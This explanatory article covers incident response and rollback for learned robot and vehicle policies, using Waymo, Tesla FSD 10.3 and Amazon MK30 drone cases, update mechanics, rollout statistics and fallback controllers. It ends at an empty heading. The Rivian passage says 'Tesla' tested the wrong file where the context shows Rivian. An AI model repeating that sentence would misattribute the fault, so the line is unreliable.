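# Incident Response and Rollback for Learned Policies on Robot and Vehicle Fleets

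## Learned policies, fleets and the steps of incident response

Incident response for a fleet of robots or vehicles means noticing that machines are misbehaving, limiting the harm, finding out what happened and returning the fleet to safe operation. One way to restore safe operation is rollback, which means returning a machine to an earlier software version. Both practices come from computing, where operators have dealt with crashed servers and intruders for decades. They are harder with robots because the software moves heavy machines and, increasingly, follows a learned policy instead of rules that a person wrote.

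A fleet here is a group of machines that run the same or nearly the same software under one operator or maker, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones or warehouse robots. The operator sends new software to the machines over the network (an over-the-air update), and the machines send back telemetry, the data they report during normal work. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes such a system at Agility Robotics, which puts humanoid robots into warehouses and factories. Its over-the-air channel carries trained models alongside ordinary software, configurations, calibrations and credentials, so a faulty model can reach the robots in the same way as a faulty program.

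### What a learned policy does

A learned policy is control software, usually a neural network, that developers train on data instead of writing by hand. It turns sensor readings into actions. Much current robotics research concerns one type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as π(A | o), the probability that the network π assigns to an action sequence A given an observation o. The observation combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. A is usually a "chunk" of the next several actions. Ordinary lower-level controllers then turn each action into motor current.

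Policies output actions in chunks because large networks are slow. NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to compute 16 actions and sends out 120 actions a second, so one chunk covers roughly 0.13 seconds of movement. During that time the robot acts on out-of-date observations, and anything meant to stop it has to interrupt the chunk. Some policies run partly or entirely off the robot, so the effect of a lost connection depends on where the policy runs. Google's Gemini Robotics keeps its main network in the cloud and only a smaller decoder on the robot, and several navigation models run on a remote workstation.

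Driverless cars usually mix learned parts with hand-written code, and their makers seldom disclose which part did what. Car incidents are therefore limited evidence about learned policies in general.

### Why the weights do not explain the action

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Kadam and Parsa find that most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. None of these weights corresponds to a rule such as "stop for a raised hand", so an engineer investigating an accident will not find a faulty line of code.

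Researchers can decode some of what a network represents internally, but this is weak evidence about why it acted. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials. On real robots, π0.5, a widely used policy, successfully handled the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. Simple classifiers could still accurately identify the newly requested object from the networks' internal activity, even though that information had little influence on the robots' movements. An investigator who relied on the classifiers to explain those movements would have wrongly concluded that the robot was going for the requested object.

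Good performance also doesn't prove that a policy uses its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy that its developers trained without showing it the instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials over 24 household-type tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them, because it could mostly infer the task from the scene alone.

Engineers therefore have to diagnose the fault largely by experiment. They run the same policy version on the recorded inputs, change one thing, and see whether the action changes. This takes time. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by nine government agencies to AI in systems that control physical processes, lists longer recovery among the effects of AI that is hard to explain. The operator also needs a forensic log, which is a protected record for reconstructing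 incidents, and the policy's lineage, which is the record of the data, earlier weights and training runs that produced that version.

### Why identical machines fail together

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A driverless Waymo taxi approaching from behind mispredicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither taxi had riders, and the collisions caused no injuries and only minor damage, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

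The two taxis shared their software, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 vehicles with the same defect. Two human drivers might also both misjudge such an odd load, but one driver's mistake would reveal little about the other's. It is uncertain how far a learned component was to blame. Driverless-car companies commonly use neural networks to predict how other vehicles will move, but Waymo entered only "NR", for not reported, in the form's field for the cause.

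A flaw shared across a fleet makes the number of failures responders face each day more variable, even if the average stays the same. Suppose each of N machines has a probability p of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np whether the machines fail independently or all together, but the variance is Np(1−p) if they fail independently and N²p(1−p) if they all fail together. With 1,000 machines and p at one in 1,000, independent failures average one a day, which a small crew can handle. If the machines only fail together, the crew sees no failures on most days, but on average once every 1,000 days it has to deal with all 1,000 machines at once.

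Real fleets fall between these two cases. Machines meet different scenes, and many policies choose actions partly at random, so two robots in the same spot may move differently. Many faults also affect only one machine. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an account of 96 robots working from a shared policy, reports a local fault somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about one per robot every 35 hours. These faults took up only 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working. A flaw in the shared policy would have affected every robot.

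Waymo has since had larger incidents. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix five times on 19 April 2026, and on 18 May seven of them drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from the regulator's file.

### The steps of a response

The US standards institute NIST publishes the usual reference for computer incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition. It covers only security incidents, so it would not cover the Phoenix collisions. Most of its procedure still applies to fleets and can be summarized in six steps.

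1. Detect. The first sign may come from telemetry, from a police officer, or from remote assistance, the people at a distance who answer a machine's questions or guide it. It may also come from a runtime monitor, a program that watches the policy while it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely.
2. Contain. The operator keeps the fault from harming anyone else, before knowing its cause. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how long each stopgap may last: some for hours, some for two weeks, some for good.
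3. Preserve evidence. Logs and the exact policy version need copying before a restart or an update overwrites them.
4. Diagnose. Investigators establish the order of events and the underlying cause.
5. Restore. The machines return to normal work on software that the operator has reason to trust.
6. Verify. The operator checks the restored machines before they go back to work and keeps watching them afterwards.

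The steps overlap and sometimes conflict. Nelson and colleagues note that watching an attacker or investigating thoroughly can delay the return to normal operation. Operators of a physical fleet usually can't leave a fault running in order to study it.

Operators need to verify a fix after installing it, because completing the installation does not show that the hazard is gone. Waymo's trouble with construction zones is an example. The company recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026. A recall is the legal process by which a vehicle maker declares a safety defect and its remedy, which for software is often an update. From 16 June, Waymo installed software meant to detect and avoid the zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall record. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls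 On The Same Day* that eight closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and taken them off freeways, still without a final fix, and California had banned them from its freeways. It is unclear whether the June software failed at its task or the cars met closures of a kind it did not cover.

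### Four ways to contain or restore, and their speed

The quickest is a fallback controller, which is a simpler, separately checked controller that takes over when the learned policy cannot be trusted. It runs on the machine and can act within a fraction of a second. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI control, and warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A fallback controller does not repair the underlying fault. In a driverless car, it typically leads to a minimal risk condition, which is the state (usually a stop) that the vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely.

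An operating restriction limits where, when or how the fleet may work, which reduces service. It takes hours to apply if the operator can send it over the network. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and every affected vehicle had this interim update the same day, while the software remedy was still in development, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. In the June recall, Waymo again used a restriction before it had a repair, this time on freeway driving, according to a separate notice from NHTSA (2026).

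A rollback can be done in hours or days because the earlier version already exists and nobody has to write or train a new one. Tesla, for example, withdrew a driving update within a day in October 2021. But the old version must still work with the current hardware, maps and data formats.

A forward fix, which repairs the fault by releasing a newer version, is the slowest option. After the Phoenix collisions, Waymo took nine days to develop and test one and a further 23 to reach the last vehicle, on 12 January 2024. In a later recall over school buses, installation alone took from 5 to 17 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Part of such a delay can be deliberate, because in a staged rollout the operator updates a small share of the fleet first and widens the release only if no fault appears. Such caution is justified for a learned policy because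 retraining to correct one behaviour can alter others.

### Three causes that call for different responses

A regression is a fault that a new version introduces. Rollback suits regressions well if the operator has kept a known-good version, which is an earlier version with evidence of safe behaviour and no sign of tampering.

Rollback cannot fix an old flaw that a new situation exposes, because the earlier versions have it too. The Phoenix recall covered all of Waymo's driverless software before the release of 20 December 2023, on systems dating back to March 2022, so the company had no unaffected version to return to. In such cases it is useful to restrict operation immediately and release a fix later. Waymo's accounts mention no restriction during the nine days before the fix; the company judged such a towing arrangement exceptionally rare. It informed the regulator on 15 December, and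 NHTSA (2024) dates the recall report 13 February 2024, a month after the last vehicle had received the new software.

In a deliberate compromise, an attacker may alter the policy, its training data or the commands that reach the machine. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an intruder who tampers with a vendor's software, which the vendor then distributes to its customers. Earlier versions may carry the same tampering, so Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups before restoring from them. In the worst intrusions, they advise replacing the hardware. An operating restriction offers little protection against an attacker who can send commands to the robots, and the operator's stop order may have to travel over a channel that the attacker controls.

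In the first hours, an operator often cannot tell which of these has occurred. If only machines with the new version misbehave, a regression is likely, and a staged rollout allows this comparison. If the previous version also fails on the recorded inputs, the flaw is older than the update. A mismatch between the installed and released files points to tampering or a faulty installation. These checks require knowing what each machine was running, which is not always simple. In the 96-robot fleet, for example, individual robots could run different policy versions while learning continued.

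### What a physical fleet changes

Bogle and Corpuz call humanoid robots "distributed systems with actuators". They list limited computing power, unreliable WiFi and a connection to cloud software, all familiar to people who run servers, and add, "Only difference: It can move." That difference makes a faulty robot harder to stop safely. The operator of a faulty server can cut its power and send the traffic elsewhere, but a drone without power falls, a walking humanoid may topple, and an arm that lets go drops its load. A car that stops dead on a freeway becomes an obstacle, and in San Francisco and Wuhan whole robotaxi fleets stopped together. A safe stop therefore depends on what the machine is doing. It may have to land, set something down or pull over first.

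It may also have to do so alone, because a command sent over a poor connection can arrive late, twice or not at all. For this reason, Agility's engineers require commands to have the same effect when repeated.

The same engineers rank quick repair above preventing failures, which is sensible when a failure loses an hour of warehouse work. It is a poor priority where the first failure can injure someone, because restoring the software does not undo the injury. In those settings, the fallback controller and staged rollout matter more, because the controller can act while the failure is unfolding and staged rollout keeps a bad update away from most of the fleet.

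## Tesla, October 2021: a driving update withdrawn within a day

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to customers who had signed up to try it early. It began withdrawing the version on Sunday because of a regression, a fault that the update had introduced, and began installing a repaired version on Monday.

The withdrawn update was version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, delivered in firmware release 2021.36.5.2. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* pointed out that the driver stays responsible for the car despite the software's name. Carscoops (2021) reported that the release was for owners with a perfect safety score, Tesla's rating of how carefully a customer drives. Tesla had already delayed the release because of a different regression, which affected left turns at traffic lights.

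Tesla described the events in its recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Customers began reporting false collision warnings and unneeded emergency braking on Sunday morning, and Tesla started containing the fault within hours. By evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will, had found the cause and had written a repaired release, 2021.36.5.3. Other teams tested that release overnight and could not reproduce the fault. Tesla began installing the release on Monday morning and decided on Tuesday to declare a recall. All 11,728 affected cars had the repaired release or a later one by 12 November.

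Tesla counted 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. The main danger was that a following car would hit a Tesla that braked for no reason. The Drive described a reported near miss in which a Tesla braked, tried to steer around an object that wasn't there, and almost hit another car. The Tesla's driver said Autopilot was off. That is plausible because emergency braking also works while a person is driving. A fault in a test release could therefore affect people who were not using the test feature.

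The first sign came from customers, and Tesla's filing mentions no automatic alarm. A robot working alone has no driver to complain.

### A communication fault that disturbed the networks

The cars' computer has two chips, one of which sleeps while a parked car is in Sentry Mode (monitoring its surroundings through its cameras) or Summon Standby Mode (ready for its owner to summon it). With the new release, communication between the chips could fail when the car woke. The neural networks that process video on the waking chip then ran less consistently than intended and sometimes produced negative velocities for other vehicles.

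The filing does not explain how a negative velocity leads to braking, but a calculation suggests how. Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a Tesla is 40 metres behind a car and both are travelling at 25 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and they will not collide. But if the network reports the car ahead's velocity as −5 metres per second, as though it were reversing, the closing speed becomes 30 metres per second and the predicted collision is 1.3 seconds away, which would justify hard braking if the reading were correct.

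A learned component therefore produced the wrong output, but nothing in Tesla's account suggests that its weights were bad. The repair restored communication between the chips, and retraining the networks would not have helped. An engineer who ran the recorded images through the same networks on an office computer might have seen good results, because that computer would have processed them at regular intervals. A replay used to diagnose a fault on any robot has to reproduce the timing of the images as well as their content.

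The trigger also helps explain the quick repair. Engineers could put a car to sleep, wake it and check for the fault, then repeat the test on the new release. A policy that misjudges one unusual scene in many thousands is much harder to test this way, as Waymo later found with school buses. Tesla's one-day repair is therefore probably a poor guide to how long it takes to fix such a policy.

### Three containment measures and their costs

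Tesla's least disruptive measure was to cancel the update on cars that had not yet installed it. Their owners only had to wait longer for new features. But a cancellation works only if it reaches the car before the car installs the update, so it can't help cars that already have the fault.

On affected cars, Tesla could also disable collision warnings and emergency braking. This stopped the false braking before a car received new software, but it also removed protection against real collisions. Tesla switched the functions back on once a car had the repaired release. The filing does not give the number of cars that went without them, or for how long. If Tesla disabled emergency braking on a car that did not install the repair until 12 November, that car could have gone without it for up to 19 days. The trade-off was defensible with an attentive driver. On a driverless car or a warehouse robot,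 the operator would have to stop the machine or restrict its work instead, because nobody on board could make up for the missing function.

The remaining measure was to roll back to what Tesla called "the nearest available version". Chief executive Elon Musk wrote, "Seeing some issues with 10.3, so rolling back to 10.2 temporarily," according to Insurance Journal (2021). Some owners instead lost the beta software entirely. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers* reported that Tesla had sent out its regular production software, which would explain the loss. Version 10.3 had also gone to new testers, who had no 10.2 to return to. That may not be the whole explanation, because an owner quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Rolled Back Full Self-Driving Beta Because Of 'Some Issues'* (2021) asked whether people who did have 10.2 had lost the beta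 too.

The rollback also did not remove the records the faulty software had created. The Drive reported that false warnings had lowered some drivers' safety scores, which Tesla's insurance product used to set monthly rates, and that the repaired release did not appear to restore the scores. Similarly, an operator that trains policies on fleet data may train the next version on episodes of unnecessary braking unless it marks the data from the affected period.

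### How a machine installs an update and returns from a bad one

Tesla's filing does not describe its installer. A common design uses two storage areas, called slots, so that one working version always remains on the machine. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes this design as used on phones. With the signature check that vehicle makers commonly add, an installation goes as follows.

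1. The maker signs the package with a secret key. The machine holds a matching public key and rejects any package whose signature does not fit.
2. The machine keeps running from its current slot. It marks the other slot as unusable for starting, then writes the new version there.
3. It reads the new slot back and compares the contents with an expected hash, a short number calculated from the data that changes if the data does.
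4. It makes the new slot the active one and restarts from it.
5. A checking program confirms that the stored data is intact and marks the new slot "successful".
6. If several attempts to start do not lead to that mark, the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, returns to the old slot.

The return in step 6 needs no network connection or operator decision, so it is valuable for a drone or robot far from a workshop. But it only happens before the new version has received its mark. After that, someone has to notice the problem and order the rollback.

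Two slots also hold only one older version. Suppose a car with this design runs good version 1, installs faulty version 2 and then receives repaired version 3. Version 3 overwrites version 1, which was in the unused slot, so the car's fallback is now the faulty version 2. An operator who wants to go back further has to keep older signed packages elsewhere and check that machines will still accept them. Machines may reject older packages to stop attackers from forcing old versions onto them. NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback* covers one such defence for vehicle computers, a version "ratchet" with hardware fuses.

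### Why a start-up check misses bad driving

The checks in this design confirm that the machine received exactly what the maker built and can start from it. A badly trained policy passes both checks because its signature is genuine, its hash matches and the computer starts normally.

Android deliberately sets a low bar for marking a slot "successful". Before an update, the system marks the running slot this way even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the device can still receive a repair. This is reasonable for a phone because it does no harm while waiting for the repair.

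Robot computers may check even less. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which many robots carry, let developers add their own test of whether a start has succeeded. There is no such test by default, and without one the board counts the start as successful, according to an NVIDIA reply to the forum question *When (and by which software component) A/B rootfs boot retry count is decremented?*. NVIDIA's *Update and Redundancy* describes a release in which duplicate slots for the main file system are also off by default.

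A more elaborate start-up test would probably also have missed Tesla's fault. The fault appeared only when the car had woken from a particular sleep mode and other vehicles were present, so a car restarting in an empty garage would have passed the test.

Operators can wait to mark an update as final until they have seen the machine work. An engineer in hadiaali's forum thread, *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, starts the new firmware once but leaves the old one as the default, so the next power-on brings the old one back. The engineer makes the new firmware permanent only after testing it. For a learned policy, the test could include supervised tasks and a comparison with the old policy on recorded inputs. These would catch frequent mistakes, though not rare ones.

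### When parts come from different releases

A policy depends on motor firmware, on calibration data that locates each camera and often on a map. If the policy and these other parts come from different releases, the machine has version skew, and rolling back only one part can cause it. For example, a robot's old policy and firmware might use joint positions, while the new ones use joint speeds. If the operator rolls back only the policy, the firmware will treat positions as speeds.

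Testing every combination of versions is rarely practical. If the policy, firmware, calibration and map each exist in three versions, there are 81 combinations, and a maker who tests each release only as a complete set has tested three of them.

In hadiaali's fleet, the main computers can be updated and rolled back over the network, but someone has to plug in a cable to change the firmware on the smaller motor and safety controllers. For thirty robots that takes a full day. Others in the thread advised treating the two as one release, taking the robot out of service and updating both together. One blamed mixed versions for most of the unexplained faults that engineers are woken up to fix. These are forum opinions, some from people who sell or build update tools, but the reasoning is sound. Treating the two as one release also means that a full rollback is only as fast as its slowest part.

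The maker may not know which combination a machine has. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), a guide to India's rules on vehicle updates, notes that an owner or mechanic may have modified a car since its last known configuration. Operators of driverless taxis and warehouse robots usually control the repairs, so their records should be better, but they still have to update them whenever a technician swaps a camera.

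### How large a test group has to be

Musk defended the release by saying that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in all conditions, so Tesla needed a public beta. The early-access customers were in effect the first stage of the rollout. Tesla does not mention in its filing that a smaller group of them received 10.3 first.

The right size for such a group depends on how rare a fault the operator wants to catch. If a fault occurs at random at a rate of λ per vehicle-hour, the probability of seeing it at least once in T vehicle-hours is 1 − e^(−λT). A hundred cars driving for 24 hours accumulate 2,400 vehicle-hours, so if a fault occurs on average once per 10,000 vehicle-hours, the chance of seeing it is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%. In nearly four out of five such trials, the operator would miss the fault and release the update to the whole fleet.

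For a 95% chance, λT has to be about 3, which here means 30,000 vehicle-hours. The hundred cars would need twelve and a half days of driving around the clock. Private cars are parked most of the day, and at one hour of driving a day they would need 300 days. Small robot fleets have the same difficulty. The 96 robots in the shared-policy fleet described earlier would need 13 days, even if all of them tested the new version continuously.

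Tesla's fault was much more common than this. The 39 reports from 11,728 cars come to about one per 300 cars over two days. If each car had the same independent chance of producing a report, a first group of 100 would have had about a 28% chance of producing at least one, and a group of 1,000 about a 96% chance. These figures are rough, since an owner may have reported twice and Tesla's containment shortened the exposure. They suggest that testing the update on about 1,000 cars for two days would probably have kept the fault from reaching the other 10,000 or so.

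A fault is harder to catch if the old version also has it, but less often. Suppose the old version brakes for no reason once per 10,000 hours and the new one twice. In 90,000 vehicle-hours, the operator would expect 9 false brakings from the old version and 18 from the new one. If it halts the rollout at 15 or more, it has about a 79% chance of catching the worse version and a 4% chance of stopping one that is no worse. This takes three times as much driving as the earlier example, and it assumes that the operator already knows the old rate and notices every event. If people report only one event in three, the required hours triple again.

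A small first stage is useful even when it is too small to prove much, because it limits the number of faults that occur while people react. If each machine has λ faults per hour of use, n machines in constant use produce an average of λnD further faults in the D hours between the first fault and the order to stop. At one fault per 10,000 hours and a delay of 12 hours, 10,000 machines would produce an average of 12 more faults, and 100 machines would produce 0.12.

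All these calculations assume that the test machines can show the fault. In November 2023, the electric-vehicle maker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificate. Its software head, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that the correct build had been on at least 1,000 test vehicles for over a month, but that someone selected the wrong link in the final step. The last check used at least two developers' vehicles, which the bad certificate did not affect. The installation hung on customers' vehicles, and about 3% of them lost most functions of the central screen. Rivian cancelled the update and at first expected some physical repairs, but then found a way to fix the vehicles over the network.

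No learned policy was involved, and the vehicles could still drive. But Tesla had done its month of testing on a different file from the one it released. Comparing the two files' hashes before release would have exposed the mix-up. Bensaid said that in future, some ordinary customer vehicles would receive an update before the wider fleet. The fault was so frequent that a few dozen of these vehicles would probably have been enough to reveal it.

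### What UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 require

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) sets out the main international rules on vehicle software updates. They would not have governed Tesla's US release, because the United States does not use UN vehicle approvals. In the EU, the rules began to apply to some newly approved vehicle types in July 2022, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

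The regulation requires a vehicle maker to have a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The maker must identify which vehicles an update is for and which other systems it may affect, and check whether it is compatible with each vehicle's last known configuration. If an update requires skilled work such as recalibrating a sensor, it may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control. The maker must protect updates against tampering and confirm that each has passed its tests. For software that affects a vehicle's legal approval, the maker must also keep a register of the versions before and after each update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the software.

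ICAT's guide suggests that makers could document a regular series of map updates just once, if the mapping system is not itself subject to approval. That saves paperwork for an ordinary navigation screen, but it would be a poor practice for a driverless car that steers by its map, because an investigator may need to know which map the car had on the day of an incident.

The regulation requires a vehicle to be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, after a "failed or interrupted update". The vehicle must also have enough power for that recovery before it starts installing. ICAT explains that a safe state is for cases where rollback is impossible or undesirable, and may mean reduced functions. This duty covers failures like Rivian's hung installation. It would not have applied to Tesla's update, which installed properly and then made cars brake for no reason. The regulation's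 specifications do not require makers to release updates in stages, or to undo an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. They do require "appropriate" processes for testing software, which leaves much to the judgment of the maker and the approval authority.

The latest amendments do not appear to change this either. The UN's vehicle-rules forum took them up in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), which summarizes the proposal as an update to the rules on software identification numbers.

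The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard. That standard, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), gives requirements and recommendations for organizations that prepare and deploy updates. It prescribes no particular technology, so it does not require two slots. It also excludes the development of vehicle functions, so it would cover packaging and delivering a driving policy but not training one.

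Both documents apply to road vehicles, and the regulation also covers trailers and farm vehicles. Operators of warehouse robots and delivery drones can use the procedures, but neither document requires them to.

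## Amazon's MK30 drones, December 2024: one update, two crashes

Tesla had hours to withdraw its faulty update, but a faulty update to Amazon's delivery drones left only seconds. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a mock house and flew back towards its landing pad. While still 217 feet (66 metres) up, it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet, over a taxiway. This account comes from *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal.

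Both drones crashed because they stopped their propellers in flight. Stopping them is correct once a drone is standing on its pad, and for many robots, cutting the power is also the emergency response.

### What the investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of one crash was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power, according to a copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the NTSB as saying that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

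According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the false altitude came from the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that light rain was falling. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB, in its final report, found no rain in the area that day. The update and the wrong altitude are well supported because both accounts include them, but rain's role is uncertain.

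Amazon had prepared the MK30 for light rain. According to the company, engineers submerged spinning motors and sprayed the drone from different angles, and the drone made more than 6,300 flights before its approval in October 2024. Such tests show that the motors tolerate water, but they show little about how later software will interpret a lidar reading, so an update to that software should include new tests of the sensor.

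No public account shows that a learned policy caused the crashes. Amazon uses machine learning to recognize people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, but nothing published connects those models to the altitude reading or to the decision that the drone had landed. *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction" only because the drones are autonomous and act on sensor data, which would also be true if all their code were hand-written. The case is still relevant to learned policies because they too can take an irreversible action based on one bad reading.

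### Seconds to act and weeks to repair

Without air resistance, an object falls 66 metres in 3.7 seconds and hits the ground at about 130 kilometres per hour. No rollback is that fast, and a remote operator would barely have time to notice the fall.

Staff had a better chance to save the second drone in the four minutes between the crashes, but they would have had to suspect a shared fault and choose a safe order. "Land" might have been the wrong order, since the first drone failed as it was about to land. Hovering would probably have gained some time, but only until the battery ran low. Operators can make this choice in advance, with a rule to hold every drone with the same software after one unexplained loss of power.

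In October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. FLYING reports that the second arrived while the crane's operator was investigating the first collision. A rule that closes the area around a lost drone might have prevented the second collision, but it would not have been enough in Pendleton, where the fault was on board.

Amazon continued delivering to customers for 32 days after the Pendleton crashes. It paused the service on 17 January 2025 and said the crashes were not the primary reason, according to GeekWire. The company said it was concerned that dust around Phoenix could produce inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases". It is unclear whether the delivery drones had the December update. If they did not, continuing deliveries was easier to defend, and the test range had served as the first stage of a staged rollout.

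The dust problem also limits what a rollback could have done. Rolling back the December update might have removed the sensitivity it introduced, but Amazon had found a related weakness in drones already serving customers. Amazon grounded the fleet and made a forward fix instead. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes, including some to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025, 86 days after the crashes.

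### The missing switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when the drone landed. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the crashes said the switches might have prevented them.

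Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that "replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident". The spokesperson also said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

The inference about the switches is still reasonable. Under the MK27's rule, a false lidar reading would have been outvoted two to one, and the motors would have kept running. Amazon's fix supports the inference. The company said it now uses several sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which suggests the December software lacked an effective cross-check.

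Amazon is right that squat switches alone do not guarantee correct landing detection. In June 2019, an experimental passenger aircraft from Aurora Flight Sciences, flying with no one on board, shut down its lift motors above a runway in Virginia. It had squat switches, but its software registered a landing if either the switches closed or the accelerometers recorded a sudden jolt. Vibration in the airframe exceeded the jolt threshold. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the landing logic did not use it in that test, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the accident.

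The rule for combining sensors can matter as much as the sensors themselves. Suppose each of three sensors falsely indicates the ground in one landing approach out of 1,000 (p = 0.001), independently of the others. If any one sensor can stop the motors, a false shutdown occurs in about 3 approaches per 1,000. If two must agree, the rate falls to about 3p², or 3 per million. But if one false reading in ten has a cause that misleads all three sensors, such as a shared software fault, the rate rises to about 100 per million. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

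### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known general design for a fallback controller in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running machine. The Simplex architecture has four parts:

- an unverified controller, which performs well but may contain faults (here, the learned policy);
- a verified controller (the fallback), which only has to keep the machine safe;
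- a monitor, which estimates the machine's state and checks it against the limits of safe operation;
- a switching rule, which decides when the verified controller takes over and when it may hand back control.

Aviation engineers call the wider practice run-time assurance. It is attractive for learned policies because the safety argument rests on the other three parts, so nobody has to prove anything about the policy's billions of weights. A bad policy update should then reduce performance rather than cause a crash. This only works if the update doesn't change those parts, because a package that replaces both the policy and the monitor can break both.

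Amazon describes a similar system on the MK30, in which a separate computer tracks the main flight-control algorithm and can transfer control to a backup controller, which then flies the drone home. The company says its redundant systems prevent any single failure from causing a loss of control. After the crashes, a spokesperson told DroneLife (2025) that "the overall architecture of the drone has performed as expected".

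That is hard to reconcile with two drones shutting off their motors in the air. The monitor may have been designed to detect a different kind of fault. A flight-control algorithm that stops the motors when it receives an altitude of zero is working as designed, so a computer checking only the algorithm would find no anomaly. Amazon has not described the monitor in enough detail to confirm this.

### How late a switch can come

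The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the verified controller can still keep the machine safe. The switch has to happen inside that set, with enough margin for the delay before the verified controller takes effect.

Suppose a drone's motors stop at height h and return to full thrust t seconds later. By then it has fallen gt²/2 and is moving at speed gt, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If full thrust is 1.5 times the drone's weight, the net deceleration is g/2, and the drone falls another gt² before it stops. It therefore survives only if h is greater than 1.5gt². This calculation assumes the thrust figure and ignores air resistance and tumbling.

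| Height when the motors stop | Time until impact | Latest time for full thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 13 feet, where the MK30 drops packages | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |
| 183 feet, the second crash | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 217 feet, the first crash | 3.7 s | 2.1 s |
| 400 feet, the MK30's maximum altitude | 5.0 s | 2.9 s |

In a fall from 217 feet, a fallback that restores thrust after three seconds acts before impact but too late to save the drone. The 2.1 seconds must also include the time needed to detect the fault, restart the motors and level the aircraft. It is much easier to block the shutdown command until other evidence confirms a landing. On the ground, waiting another second to shut down usually does little harm, provided people keep clear of the propellers.

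A safety filter applies the same idea to every action. It makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the machine inside the recoverable set, rather than taking over completely. Suppose a drone can slow its descent at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. At descent speed v it needs v/2 + v²/10 metres to stop, so the filter can allow 10 metres per second at a height of 15 metres but only 5 metres per second at a height of 5 metres. If the policy commands 8 metres per second at the lower height, the filter reduces it to 5.

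### Why the monitor needs its own evidence

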